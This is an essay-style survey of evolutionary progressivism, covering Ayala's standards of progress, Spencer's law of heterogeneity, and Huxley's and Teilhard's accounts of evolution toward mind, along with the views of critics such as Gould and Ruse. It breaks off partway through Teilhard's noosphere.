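# Does evolution tend toward higher value? Evolutionary progressivism and its critics

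## What it means to say that evolution makes progress

Evolutionary progressivism is the view that evolution inherently tends toward better forms, not just different ones. Its adherents have mostly expected complexity, mind and goodness to rise together, first in living things and then in human culture and technology. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer held that progress was a law of nature. The biologist Julian Huxley and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin developed the best-known twentieth-century versions of the view, and the writer Robert Wright and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have extended it to societies and machines. Its critics include the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought life's apparent progress was a statistical by-product, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who accepts in his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" that life has progressed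 but denies that this guarantees the survival of anything people value.

"Evolution makes progress" can mean several things, so progressivists and their critics are often arguing about different claims. Some of these claims are about fossils and others are about ethics, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Types that leave more offspring become more common. When biologists write that selection "favours" a trait, they mean only that the trait spreads in this way, not that anyone chooses it.

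A small difference in reproductive rate is enough for a variant to take over a population. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 1.1 descendants per generation for every one that the others leave. After fifty generations the variant makes up about a tenth of the population, and after a hundred about 93 per cent. The result is the same whether the variant improves the bacterium's ability to sense food or removes a sense that had become more of a burden than a benefit.

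The quantity in that calculation is fitness, the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment. The definition refers to expected success because a fit individual may be unlucky and die young. *Values in evolutionary biology* (De Cesare, 2022) gives a common version, on which X is fitter than Y in environment E if X has the propensity to leave more offspring than Y in E. Philosophers still disagree about how to measure this propensity other than by counting the offspring afterwards. On any version, fitness is a property of a type in a particular environment, not a measure of its worth.

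The variants come from mutations, which have causes but are random in the sense that they do not arise because an animal needs them. In *Science and Values*, Michael Ruse (2012) gives the example of an animal that would do well with a red coat for camouflage but is as likely to get a variant that tends toward yellow or green.

Tapeworms evolved from free-living flatworms that had a mouth and a gut, but an adult tapeworm has neither. It lives in its host's intestine, surrounded by food the host has already digested, and absorbs that food through its skin. A gut is of no use there, and a worm that put less energy into gut tissue had more for eggs. Over enough generations the organ disappeared. Each loss that selection favoured made the worm fitter inside its host, though it would starve in a pond. These losses also reduced the number of different kinds of parts in its body, a common measure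 of complexity.

### A direction and a standard

Whether the tapeworm's evolution counts as progress depends on the standard used to judge it. Francisco Ayala, a Spanish-American geneticist who returned to the subject from the 1970s until late in his life, analysed the idea of progress more carefully than most. According to Moya and Latorre (2024), in *Francisco J. Ayala*, he distinguished progress from three things that people confuse with it: change; evolution, which is prolonged change; and a trend, which is a lasting change in one direction in some measured feature of a group, such as its average or its maximum. Progress is a trend in which the feature gets better, so that later members of the sequence improve on earlier ones.

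Measurement can establish the descriptive half of that definition but not the evaluative half, because "better" needs a standard that somebody has to supply. Ayala did not think the standard had to be a moral one, since a thing can be better at something without being morally good.

Moya and Latorre list three standards that Ayala considered: efficiency, abundance and complexity. These standards rank organisms differently. Bacteria and archaea, both single-celled, are the most abundant and diverse living things on Earth, so they rank highest by abundance. Efficiency, if it means fitness, is hard to compare across millions of years because the environments in which each type was fit no longer exist. Sharks and orchids rank above bacteria in complexity, and the tapeworm ranks below its ancestors. Ayala hoped to measure complexity by the amount of genetic information an organism carries, but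 conceded in 1982 that nobody could yet measure that amount.

Ayala's abstract in *Human Evolution and Progress*, on the website of CARTA, a research centre for human origins, adds that one organism can be ahead of another by one standard and behind by a different one. For example, bacteria can make all their own components, but humans have to eat other organisms to get theirs. He also asked that claims of progress specify whether they cover all of life or a single line of descent, and whether the improvement is continuous or only a net gain after setbacks. His preferred standard was the ability to obtain and process information about the environment. Humans rank first by that standard, but Ayala claimed only that it shows net progress in particular lines of descent, which is much weaker than a law of progress.

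Choosing such a standard is legitimate if writers state it and keep to it, but many do not. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, describes a slip he has seen in discussions of complexity. An author defines complexity as the number of levels at which parts nest inside wholes, shows that this number has risen over the history of life, and then claims that humans are a new level of complexity because they have language. Language may well be complex in some sense, but it has no obvious connection with nested parts.

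Critics of progress also slip into value judgments. *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy*, a paper on salamanders that keep their larval form for life, contains the familiar argument that persistence is the sole measure of evolutionary success and that bacteria are therefore wildly successful. But persistence is also a standard, and "success" is a word of praise. The palaeobiologist McShea asks readers to imagine a species that expands by stripping its environment and destroying its competitors. Most people would hesitate to call it a success, however long it lasted. McShea points out that a writer who wants to avoid values altogether can write "trend".

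Biologists still need some notion of improvement to explain what a polar bear's coat is for. De Cesare reports that McShea and the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg met this need by separating instrumental from intrinsic value. The thick coat is good for insulation, and insulation is good for surviving and reproducing, but biology does not show that the survival of polar bears is good in itself.

Within that limit, some improvement is easy to find. De Cesare (2026), in *Organic Progress and Evolutionary Theory*, argues that the theory of evolution itself implies a local kind of progress. If an environmental problem stays roughly constant, a trait has the function of meeting it, some variants do so better than others, and nothing else interferes, selection will improve the trait. Her examples include the swimming limbs of seals, thicker shells that protect against predators, and a long-running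 laboratory experiment in which the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolved to grow faster than its ancestors. Gatti (2026), in a review of the same title, objects that she does not fully explain what makes one way of functioning better than another beyond its effect on survival and reproduction. The objection seems fair, but it weakens any larger conclusion more than it weakens examples like the seal's, because we can say that a limb has become better for swimming without deciding whether this makes the world better.

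### The five claims

A full progressivist wants a good deal more than seals that swim well. The view needs all of the following:

1. Complexity and mind have risen over the history of life.
2. Something in evolution pushed them up.
3. They would rise again if the history of life ran a second time.
4. What rises is good, or brings good with it.
5. The rise will continue.

The second and third claims are needed because of the word "tends". Someone who accepted only the first and fourth would believe that progress happened by chance, which is a respectable but different view.

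Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, complexity can rise without anything pushing it upward. Life began near the minimum complexity possible for a living thing, a limit that Gould pictured as a wall. Lineages that wander at random from there can spread in only one direction, so the maximum complexity among them will rise over time even if no lineage is more likely to gain parts than to lose them. TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* illustrates the argument with a curve that begins against the wall and later spreads away from it. Biologists call this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven one, and which kind life shows is an empirical question.

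Even a real evolutionary tendency toward some trait would not guarantee the same outcome if evolution were rerun, because it could affect only the lineages that exist. Selection might favor larger brains in every lineage of active land animals, but a rerun might never produce land animals, or an asteroid might wipe them out early. Gould held that a replay would not resemble the actual history of life on Earth.

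Even if evolution dependably produces some outcome, it does not follow that the outcome is good. Parasitism has evolved repeatedly in unrelated lineages, and a biologist could predict with some confidence that parasites would appear in any second history of life, yet few people would conclude that parasites make the world better. Minds might turn out to be just as repeatable, but whether their arrival was good would depend on what life was like for the creatures that had them, which cannot be learned by counting independent origins.

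Finally, even if what increases is good, the increase may not last. Cave animals have often lost their ancestors' eyes, because eyes are a liability in the dark. Ruse makes the same point about large brains, which need a steady supply of hard-to-get protein and are worth having only where an animal can find it. If selection produced minds because they helped animals survive and reproduce, it could remove them when they no longer did. Bostrom's argument concerns this last possibility.

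Evolutionary progress also requires all of these claims to be true, so their uncertainties compound. A reader who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all of them together about a 33% chance. Many people who feel sure of evolutionary progress are sure of the first claim and have extended that confidence to the others.

### The ladder, the inner drive and Darwin

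People ranked living things long before there was a theory of evolution. Aristotle graded animals by how they reproduce, from insects that produce only a grub up to animals with blood that bear live young. Medieval writers incorporated these grades into a great chain of being that ran from the lowest creatures up to God. The ladder that Ramon Lull described in 1305 had orders of angels above humanity. Each kind had a fixed place in the chain.

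By the end of the eighteenth century, some thinkers had begun to see the ladder of living things as a development over time. Erasmus Darwin, a physician and Charles Darwin's grandfather, wrote verses in which "imperious man" arises from a microscopic speck. In 1794 he compared the natural origin of living things with the growing wisdom and happiness of the world's inhabitants. Ruse quotes both passages as evidence that biological and social progress were a single idea from the beginning.

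Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed a mechanism in 1809. He thought that an inherent tendency made each line of organisms steadily more complex. A second process adapted them to their surroundings, as animals passed on the effects of using or neglecting their organs. On this theory, simple creatures still exist because simple life keeps arising anew. Lamarck's view contains the second claim in its purest form, since the drive toward complexity comes from within the organism and the environment only causes deviations from that path.

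Later in the century, several such theories appeared that biologists came to call orthogenesis. They held that evolution follows a straight line under an internal drive, usually toward a goal. The Swiss botanist Carl Nägeli wrote in 1884 of an "inner perfecting principle". Wilhelm Haacke coined the word "orthogenesis" in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it five years later. Not everyone who used the word believed in a goal, and some supporters thought the drive could carry a species past the point of usefulness and into extinction, which would be a driven trend without progress. Biologists largely abandoned these theories in the first half of the twentieth century, once they had joined genetics to natural selection, because random mutation offered no inner drive and selection could explain the straight-line trends that were real.

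Charles Darwin wrote on both sides of the question. Near the end of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he reasoned that because natural selection works only for the good of each being, "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress ...". But in a private letter, *To Alpheus Hyatt* (4 December 1872), he said he was convinced that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists", and complained that writers seldom define what they mean by the phrase. Hyatt, an American palaeontologist, had asked him how selection could explain ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of the squid, whose last species looked degraded beside earlier ones. Darwin suggested that a group losing ground to better competitors might readapt to simpler conditions.

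The two statements are less contradictory than they look, because in the letter Darwin rejects an inner drive, while his sentence in the *Origin* depends on competition. He thought that later species must be "higher" only in the sense that each had some advantage over the forms it replaced. The step from many local victories to perfection is weak. A species may beat its rivals in one setting and then lose to another species in a new setting, so the successive winners can't be ranked on a common scale. Winning every contest, as the tapeworm's ancestors did, therefore doesn't imply progress toward perfection. Darwin seems to have seen the problem, because in the 1872 edition of the *Origin* he wrote that natural selection "does not necessarily include progressive development".

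### Ruse on why the idea survived

If selection gives so little support to progress, it is odd that so many evolutionists have believed in it. Ruse's explanation, in *Monad to Man* (1996), is that belief in social progress shaped evolutionary biology from the start and never left. (A monad, in the old usage of the title, is the simplest of organisms.)

Ruse concluded that biologists had kept their belief in progress but had learned to keep it out of their professional papers. In his later account of the work, he says he began with two rival hypotheses. The philosopher Ernan McMullin had suggested that as a science matures, the demand for consistency and prediction gradually removes cultural values. Ruse's own guess was that cultural values still shaped biology, and that biologists who had lost faith in social progress now rejected biological progress as well. Neither hypothesis fitted the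 evidence. Late twentieth-century issues of *Evolution* and *American Naturalist*, two leading professional journals, contained no talk of progress. Yet Ronald Fisher, Theodosius Dobzhansky, Julian Huxley and others among the field's most eminent biologists had believed in it, and they or their successors said so in popular books, presidential addresses and museum displays. Ruse found a clue to the explanation in the letters of the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who worried a great deal about whether other scientists would take his field seriously.

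He applied the same test to the opponents. Gould rejected biological progress partly because he thought the idea led to the ranking of human races, and he was fairly open about this motive.

In his Wilson Quarterly review of Ruse's *Monad to Man*, David Reich objects that Ruse asserts, but does not really prove, that Fisher's enthusiasm for improving humanity by selective breeding distorted his scientific work. The case matters because Fisher helped to give natural selection its mathematics, and biologists who share none of his hopes still use his equations. Reich found Ruse more convincing on Gould and on the biologist Edward O. Wilson, who openly combined a faith in cultural progress with a faith in biological progress.

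Even if Ruse is right about all of them, a disreputable origin would not make any of the five claims false, just as Gould's decent motives do not make his denials true. But the history is a reason to check whether a given author found progress in the living world or brought the idea from politics. Herbert Spencer is an obvious case to check, since he had a theory of social progress before Darwin published anything on natural selection.

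## Herbert Spencer: progress as a law of nature

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) seems to have taken his idea of progress from politics and applied it to nature. He was a railway engineer turned journalist, and his first book, *Social Statics* (1851), dealt with liberty and the conditions of human happiness and predicted that humanity would eventually become completely adapted to life in society. He later looked for a law of nature that would make such improvement necessary. This search grew into a nine-volume system covering biology, psychology, sociology and ethics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, his books sold about a million copies in his lifetime.

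### From the uniform to the varied

Spencer first set out the law in his 1857 essay *Progress: Its Law and Cause*. He complained that people call a change progress only because it makes them happier, and proposed to ask instead what all these changes have in common. He found his answer in German embryology, especially the work of Karl Ernst von Baer. An embryo begins as a germ that looks the same throughout. One part becomes different from another, differences then appear within each part, and the process repeats until tissues and organs form. Spencer called this a change from the homogeneous (alike in all its parts) to the heterogeneous (made of unlike parts), and claimed that all other progress was the same change.

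Spencer then looked for the same pattern everywhere. In his account, a diffuse cloud of matter became a sun with planets that differ in size, heat and speed. A molten Earth acquired a crust, oceans, mountains and climates. Tribes in which every man hunted, fought and built for himself became nations of specialists. Languages with only nouns and verbs gained articles, adverbs, moods and tenses.

Spencer's most elaborate example traces writing, painting and sculpture to the painted walls of Egyptian and Assyrian temples and palaces. People who used such pictures to record events shortened the most common ones into symbols, which in Egypt became hieroglyphs. Because pictures could not convey proper names, some signs came to stand for sounds, and he thought these signs led to alphabets and eventually print. Sculpture began when carvers cut an outline around each painted figure. They then chiselled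 away the stone between figures to leave them in relief, and later detached them as statues, many of which still had a block at the back where the wall had been. Much later, painting and sculpture separated from each other and from religion, and painting divided into landscape, still life and other kinds.

This family tree is ingenious, and parts of it are probably right, but Spencer changed what he was counting partway through. Egyptian scribes used hundreds of signs and an alphabet needs a couple of dozen, so writing became simpler if measured by the number of different parts. Spencer still found increasing complexity because he switched to counting the world's alphabets. McShea found the same kind of slip in later discussions of complexity.

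This looseness also let Spencer present a racial ranking as a fact of anatomy. He placed Europeans above Aboriginal Australians partly on the grounds that Europeans had longer and more massive legs, which differed more from their arms and so made their bodies more heterogeneous. By that measure, the jerboa, a desert rodent with huge hind legs and tiny front ones, would rank well above both groups. Spencer probably decided on the ranking before he chose the measurement.

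Spencer was cautious about the history of life. He thought the fossils known in 1857 were too few to prove that later organisms were more heterogeneous than earlier ones. They seemed to him to suggest it, since fishes appeared before reptiles, and reptiles before birds and mammals. But the zoologist T. H. Huxley, Julian Huxley's grandfather, considered the evidence inconclusive, and Spencer left the question open out of respect for him. In a later footnote, Spencer reported that Huxley had since changed his mind.

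### Why differences multiply

Spencer wanted to show that his law was necessary. He compared it with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were only observed regularities until physicists could derive them from gravity. Spencer sought to derive his own law from the principle that "every active force produces more than one change".

Lighting a candle, for example, starts a chemical reaction that gives off heat, light, water vapour and carbonic acid. The heat melts the tallow and sets up currents in the air. The vapour may condense on something cold, and a leaf may take up the carbon. Each effect then causes several more.

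Spencer explained the division of labour in the same way. Suppose one member of a tribe has a talent for making weapons. The others offer him things in exchange for weapons, so he makes more of them. His skill improves with practice, and theirs declines because they have stopped making their own. He takes mats from whoever makes the best mats and fishing gear from whoever makes the best fishing gear, so those people begin to specialise too. Later somebody substitutes bronze for stone. Demand grows until the bronze-maker has no time to shape the finished articles and leaves that to others, so making bronze becomes a separate trade. Bronze tools then change how people build, carve and dress.

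Spencer argued that a force produces more varied results when it acts on something more varied. He thought that an electric telegraph would change almost nothing in a small community in the Hebrides, whereas its effects in England were too many to count. Complexity should therefore increase at a growing rate.

Causes do have many effects, but these need not make the world more varied, because some of them remove differences. The candle's heat spreads through the room until everything in it is at about the same temperature. Spencer's own list of the effects of railways includes making prices more equal across the country. To establish his law, he had to show that the effects that create differences outweigh those that remove them, and his principle gives no reason to expect that. Merz (1906), a historian of European thought, wrote that Spencer reached the formula by "incomplete induction"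 and then generalised it to everything that exists.

Spencer's account of living things is better, and much more modest. He imagined the islands of the East Indies slowly rising to form a continent. Each species would spread into new country, some members toward the equator and others into the mountains, and would meet unfamiliar food, weather and predators. A thousand species would become several thousand. Most of the new forms would probably be no more complex than their ancestors, and some that had taken up simpler habits would be less complex. But occasionally a population would meet more demanding circumstances and become slightly more complex.

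Spencer thought this was enough to make living things more complex over time. It may be, but nothing in his account makes gains in complexity more common than losses. He called the increase a law, but it looks more like a passive trend than a driven one.

### What *First Principles* added

In *First Principles* (1862), Spencer tried to explain how the process starts and where it stops. He also narrowed his definition, because variety alone was too broad a test. Breaking a vase, for example, makes it more varied. He now required that the parts also become more definite and more integrated, or joined into a connected whole. A nation of specialists qualifies because, for example, its bakers depend on its millers.

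He argued that the process starts because outside forces never act equally on all parts of a uniform thing, so it cannot stay uniform. The surface of a cooling planet, for example, loses heat before the interior does. The liverwort *Marchantia* produces small discs that are alike on both faces and may land either way up. Whichever face is underneath grows rootlets, and the other grows pores. An amoeba, by contrast, has almost no distinct parts. Spencer's explanation was that its inside keeps becoming its outside, so no part stays in one situation long enough to change.

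In all these cases something uneven already surrounds the uniform thing. The disc grows differently on its two faces because soil lies below it and air above. The universe as a whole has no surroundings, so the principle can't explain how variety began. The Gifford lecture *Mr. Spencer's Interpretation of Evolution* went further and denied that the homogeneous is necessarily unstable. Spencer admitted that unequal exposure can't explain why one of two eggs under the same hen becomes a duckling and the other a chicken. He attributed the difference to heredity, which he did not claim to understand. He suspected that it was a store of changes that earlier generations had undergone during their lives.

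Spencer thought evolution ends in what he called equilibration. He argued that anything that moves loses motion to whatever resists it, so every motion must eventually come into balance with the forces that oppose it. He applied this to planets, organisms and societies, and finally to the fit between people's desires and their circumstances. He concluded that evolution could end only in "the greatest perfection and the most complete happiness".

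Physics doesn't support Spencer's claim that equilibrium brings happiness. A stone at the bottom of a hill is in equilibrium, and so is a corpse at room temperature. People can bring their desires into line with their circumstances by satisfying the desires or by losing them, as a prisoner might stop wanting anything outside his cell. Nothing about force and resistance makes satisfaction more likely than loss.

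### From complexity to happiness

The 1857 essay contains a similar jump. Spencer set happiness aside at the start to study change by itself, but he ended by calling progress "not a thing within human control, but a beneficent necessity". Nothing in between supports the word "beneficent". He had argued that progress was beneficent in *Social Statics*, but that argument depended on adaptation, not complexity.

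Spencer understood happiness as a surplus of pleasure over pain, which a creature had when it was fully adapted to its surroundings. He thought people suffer and do wrong because their nature does not yet fit life among other people. He also believed that faculties grow stronger with exercise and weaker with neglect, and that children inherit the result. Since social life exercises sympathy and self-restraint more and aggression less, each generation should be born slightly better suited to it. Once the fit was complete, wrongdoing would have no cause. He called the chapter on this "The Evanescence of Evil". In an 1860 prospectus for his system, he described the final balance between human nature and its conditions as "at once the moral ideal and the limit towards which we are progressing".

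Spencer worked out the psychology in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), which became the first part of *The Principles of Ethics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* explains his view that people come to associate actions that bring pleasure with pleasant feelings and approval. They pass these associations on biologically, so later generations feel as intuitions what earlier ones learned. Eventually people would enjoy doing what they ought to do. Most parents are already close to this when they feed their own children. Spencer expected pleasure in giving pleasure to become universal.

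Spencer's ethical standard was happiness, not survival, although T. H. Huxley and the philosopher G. E. Moore accused him of confusing the two. He called the rules for perfectly adapted people "absolute ethics". The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that nobody can picture such people well enough to deduce their rules, and that the rules would be a poor guide for people as they are.

Spencer had a "relative ethics" for the stages before perfection. *From Optimism to Pessimism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, gives the example of conquerors who began to enslave captives they would once have killed. Spencer held that slavery was absolutely wrong but that enslaving captives was a relative advance over killing them.

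### Without inherited habits

Spencer's prediction that humans will adapt completely to social life depends on children inheriting what their parents acquired, as Lamarck had supposed. If, for example, a lifetime in society closes a tenth of the gap between a person's nature and what social life demands, and children start where their parents left off, about a third of the gap remains after ten generations and about half of one per cent after fifty. Without this inheritance, every generation starts with the same gap and closes only a tenth of it.

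Genetic evidence contradicts Spencer on this. Practising patience for a lifetime does not alter the genes in egg or sperm so as to produce a more patient child. After Darwin published, Spencer accepted natural selection as an addition to the inheritance of habits, not a replacement for it. In a note to the reprinted 1857 essay, he observed that effects multiply whichever way organisms adapt, which is a fair defence of the essay but not of his ethics.

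Even with Lamarckian inheritance, the calculation holds only if society stays the same while people adapt to it. Spencer thought society was becoming more complicated at an increasing rate, so people would have to keep adapting to new conditions until the changes gradually stopped.

Spencer had another argument, which works without Lamarckian inheritance. Groups whose members restrain themselves cooperate better, and so, he wrote, they tend "to survive and spread". This requires only that groups differ and that the differences last, whether through genes or through teaching. But it supports a much weaker conclusion. A group can prosper by treating its own members well and its neighbours badly. Within a group, someone who benefits from other people's restraint without showing any may leave more children than they do. And selection among groups will stop improving conduct once further improvement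 no longer helps a group survive, which could happen well before duty is always a pleasure. Teaching does pass on acquired habits, as Spencer wanted heredity to do, but a generation can fail to teach them.

### Decline and dissolution

Spencer put more limits on his law than its reputation suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes progress in his theory as necessary "only overall" and not directed toward a goal. He accepted that species could become simpler and that some human groups might have degenerated, and he pictured descent as a branching tree. He also claimed to have found the law and cause only of the progress "that is known to us", because the origin of the solar system in a cloud of matter was still a hypothesis.

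The largest limit is dissolution. Spencer had already written in 1862 that things grow more varied and more integrated only until their conditions allow no more, and then begin to disintegrate. In later editions of *First Principles*, he added a chapter on dissolution and treated it as the opposite of evolution. Matter draws together and loses motion during evolution, and it absorbs motion and scatters during dissolution. Everything is always undergoing one or the other on balance. An animal grows, alternates between gain and loss in middle life, and finally decays.

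This is hard to reconcile with his promise of perfection. If everything that evolves eventually dissolves, human society will too, and complete happiness is at best a high point before extinction. Spencer considered whether everything would end in a "Universal Death", with all motion spent. He replied that the same reasoning, carried further, implied a new Universal Life afterwards, but he thought it unwise to treat this as more than an answer to the inference of Universal Death.

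## Julian Huxley and Teilhard de Chardin: evolution toward mind

The zoologist Julian Huxley (1887–1975), later the first director-general of UNESCO, wanted to keep the idea of evolutionary progress without Spencer's theory of inherited habits or the inner drives of orthogenesis. In his youth he had admired Henri Bergson, the French philosopher who attributed evolution to an *élan vital*, or vital impulse. But in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), which gave the union of genetics with natural selection its name, he wrote that biologists no more needed such an impulse to explain progress than to explain how parasites degenerate.

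Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who helped to discover the Peking Man fossils, described evolution's past much as Huxley did but, unlike Huxley, believed that a drive lay behind it. He and Huxley met in Paris in 1946 and corresponded afterwards. Both thought that evolution had led to mind and that humanity now carried it forward, but they disagreed about why this had happened and therefore about what to expect next.

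### Control and independence

Huxley began with the usual objections to the idea of evolutionary progress. A tapeworm is as well adapted to its surroundings as a bird, and the lamp-shell *Lingula*, a small marine animal, has stayed the same for hundreds of millions of years. He replied that such cases refute only the claim that progress is universal and compulsory, and he claimed neither. He argued that the car was an advance on the horse even though pack animals are still better on some tracks. He looked for some respect in which the most capable organisms of each period outdid those of the period before.

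Huxley looked for progress in what palaeontologists call dominant groups, which branch into many forms while their competitors dwindle. In the ancient seas, trilobites gave way to sea-scorpions, then jawless armoured vertebrates, and then true fishes. On land, amphibians gave way to reptiles, and then mammals. The later groups were generally faster and stronger, with sharper senses, larger brains and steadier conditions inside the body. Simple sea animals have blood as salty as the water around them, so it changes when the water does. The higher fishes keep their blood chemistry nearly constant, and birds and mammals keep their blood temperature constant too. Reptiles, with a waterproof skin and a shelled egg, could spend their whole lives on land, whereas most amphibians still start theirs in water.

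Huxley defined evolutionary progress as a rise in the upper level of organisms' control over their environment and of their independence from changes in it. Progress in this sense could continue even if the average organism did not improve and most lineages stood still or degenerated. Huxley noted that Spencer had already treated independence as a mark of advance.

Huxley thought natural selection was enough to explain evolutionary progress. On land, where temperature changes quickly, an animal that keeps itself warm can be active for more hours and in more places. In the sea, the benefit would have been too small for temperature regulation to evolve, although it served whales well after their ancestors brought it from the land. No animal had to evolve a trait because its remote descendants would need it.

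### The one line left open

Huxley thought most lineages had become better at their own way of life without getting any nearer to mind. He called this specialisation, meaning improvement for one mode of life that sacrifices other uses of the same organs. A horse's leg, for example, is excellent for running but will never become a hand. He defined progress, by contrast, as "an improvement in efficiency of living in general".

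Specialised lines eventually stop changing much, and even progressive ones can stop advancing. On Huxley's dating, ants and bees had made no advance since the Oligocene, which ended about 23 million years ago, and birds had stopped in the Miocene, the next epoch. He argued by elimination that only our ancestors could have developed speech and conceptual thought. Insects breathe through tubes that work only in very small bodies, so they are cold-blooded and depend on instinct. Molluscs had advanced greatly only in water. Birds had warm blood, which Huxley thought the finer functions of a brain required, but their forelimbs had become wings. Among mammals, only life in the trees turned paws into hands and made sight more important than smell, and only an animal that then came down had its hands free. That animal also had to bear its young one at a time, because a long childhood of learning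 was otherwise impossible.

Huxley saw evolution as "a series of blind alleys" with a single exception. He wrote that progress "hangs on but a single thread". If humans died out, he did not expect any ape to take their place, because the apes had specialised too.

Huxley's argument proves less than he wanted. He had one example of a species with conceptual thought, and he treated nearly every feature of its history as a requirement. He gave good reasons to think that insects and birds, with the bodies they have, will not develop speech. His reasons were much weaker for ruling out what the descendants of some obscure, unspecialised animal might do in another hundred million years, since by his own account new dominant groups come from such animals. But he did accept that if only one lineage can still progress, there is no guarantee that progress will continue.

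### Did Huxley choose a standard to fit the winner?

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that talk of evolutionary progress reflected man's tendency "to pat himself on the back". Huxley answered that humans have more control over nature than monkeys do, and depend less on their surroundings. He added that a philosophical tapeworm would have to admit that its own kind was a degenerate dead end. A contemporary review, American Scientist's *Evolution*, agreed that Huxley's definition of progress did not assume that humans were an improvement on earlier life.

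That defence is partly right. Huxley could describe control and independence without mentioning people, and these criteria place sea-scorpions above trilobites, neither of which is our ancestor. But his procedure presupposed which organisms would rank highest, because he told biologists to begin with "so-called higher" organisms and find out what these have in common. A biologist who begins with mammals will list things that mammals do well, but one who begins with parasites might choose the number of eggs laid as the measure.

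Huxley's criterion for dominance was also a problem. He had identified dominant groups by their branching into many forms, but humans are one species. He called them the only exception to the rule and counted their division of labour instead. Insects, which he later credited with more than half a million species, meet the criterion without an exception. His exception for humans is hard to accept because they are the one species in dispute.

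Huxley's distinction between specialisation and progress also depends on hindsight. Lungs and wings each opened up a new environment, but he classed the wing as a specialisation because birds went no further, and the lung as an advance because some air-breathing animals did. "Further" here means further along the route that led to humans. Huxley said that in evolutionary history "we can and must judge by final results". A naturalist alive when lungs first evolved could not have known which kind of change they were.

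Independence is awkward for humans too, since in Ayala's comparison of how organisms get their components, bacteria come out as the more independent.

Huxley's criteria probably do identify a real general capability that has reached higher levels over time. But he did not show that someone who didn't know how evolution turned out would have chosen that capability as the standard of progress. And because he tracked only the upper level, a passive trend would also produce the rise he described.

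### From trustee to managing director

For life before humans, Huxley used "progress" as a biological term for increasing control and independence, without claiming that these were good in themselves. He changed the standard once there were animals that could formulate values. He held that human progress consists in richer aesthetic, intellectual and spiritual experience, and that power over nature is only a means to it. Spencer had similarly moved from complexity to happiness, but he presented the move as a deduction, whereas Huxley said openly that he was changing the standard. Because Huxley's two kinds of progress are different, a long rise in control is no evidence that human progress will follow.

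"Purposes in life are made, not found," Huxley wrote. He thought people who found a purpose in evolution were making the same mistake as ancestors who found anger in storms. Yet he still wanted evolution's past direction to guide the choice of purposes. Unless people went on increasing their control, knowledge and depth of feeling, he warned, they would be no more in the main line of progress than a sea-urchin. These positions fit together badly. If we make our own purposes, a departure from the main line is no objection to them. (He tried to connect evolution and morality more closely in a 1943 lecture, and later called the attempt inadequate.)

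Huxley concluded that man had become "the trustee of evolution". In 1942 he saw this job partly as breeding people to raise the average person's mental powers to the level of the best one in a thousand, or even ten thousand. He also discussed a scheme, which the geneticist Hermann Muller had advocated, for using the sperm of a few highly endowed men to father the whole next generation. He thought that people might develop true castes under such a system, some of them with altruistic instincts like those of social insects. He also hoped that people could develop telepathy, if it turned out to exist.

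Huxley's 1957 essay "Transhumanism", in *New Bottles for New Wine*, put more weight on education and social conditions. He wrote that humanity was like someone suddenly appointed "managing director of the biggest business of all", the business of evolution, with no warning and no right to refuse. Humanity's job was to realise its possibilities as fully as it could. Huxley thought most people used only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacities, and that scientists should explore human nature as thoroughly as geographers had explored the Earth. He suggested that people could learn techniques for spiritual peace, as they do for dancing and tennis. He also wanted a policy to slow population growth, and called ugly towns immoral because he considered beauty indispensable.

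If people did all this, humanity as a whole could transcend itself, "man remaining man" but with new possibilities. Huxley proposed the name transhumanism for the belief that this is possible. Later transhumanists have generally expected more from technology that alters the body and brain.

The duty he described doesn't depend on his theory of progress. People's choices now affect which other species survive, and may eventually affect what their own descendants are like. People are responsible for these results even if evolution had no direction before them. In that case, though, they can learn from the history of life that they have this responsibility, but very little about how to carry it out.

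### Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness

Teilhard found the purpose in evolution itself. His Jesuit superiors forbade him to publish, so *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared only after his death, in 1955, and in English in 1959. Its central law is that matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more elaborately organised. Particles combine into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into cells, and cells into bodies, some of which have brains. Consciousness increases along the series and has so far reached its highest level in humans.

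The law rests on Teilhard's claim that all matter has at least a trace of consciousness. He argued that nothing entirely new can appear in evolution, and that whatever emerges late must have existed earlier in some faint form. Since humans are conscious, the matter they evolved from, even its molecules, must have been conscious to some degree. He concluded that everything has an outside, which physics describes, and an inside, which he called the "within". Sherman's *An Ever Diverse Pair* quotes Teilhard's demand for an account of the universe that covers "the interior as well as the exterior of things".

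Teilhard divided energy into two corresponding kinds. Tangential energy is the ordinary kind that physicists measure, and it links things at the same level. Radial energy, which he also called spiritual or psychic energy, draws a thing toward greater complexity and a more concentrated inner life. In his account, evolution is the continual growth of radial energy beneath the physical changes that scientists observe.

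Nobody can directly observe the inner side of another creature, so Teilhard used the brain as a gauge. He thought inwardness in animals was roughly proportional to the development of their brains, and that the growth of brains therefore showed which way evolution was heading. He considered primates the purest case. In the ancestors of humans, he thought, a tiny physical change was finally enough to turn consciousness back on itself, much as a little more heat turns hot water into steam, so that an animal that already knew things became aware that it knew them.

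Teilhard thought that reflection gave rise to the noosphere, his name for a layer of thought around the Earth, on top of the layer of living things. Huxley's introduction to the English edition explains how Teilhard expected it to develop. Because the Earth is a globe, people who spread outward run into one another, whereas on an endless plain their ideas would thin out. Human populations began to diverge, but migration and intermarriage kept them a single species, while birds split into some 8,500. Cultures diverged later, and then trade and travel began to bring them together again. Teilhard thought that as populations grew and communications improved, minds would press together into an organised web of increasing intensity. In 1952, at the University of California, he compared the noosphere to a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles along a spiral path to very high energies.

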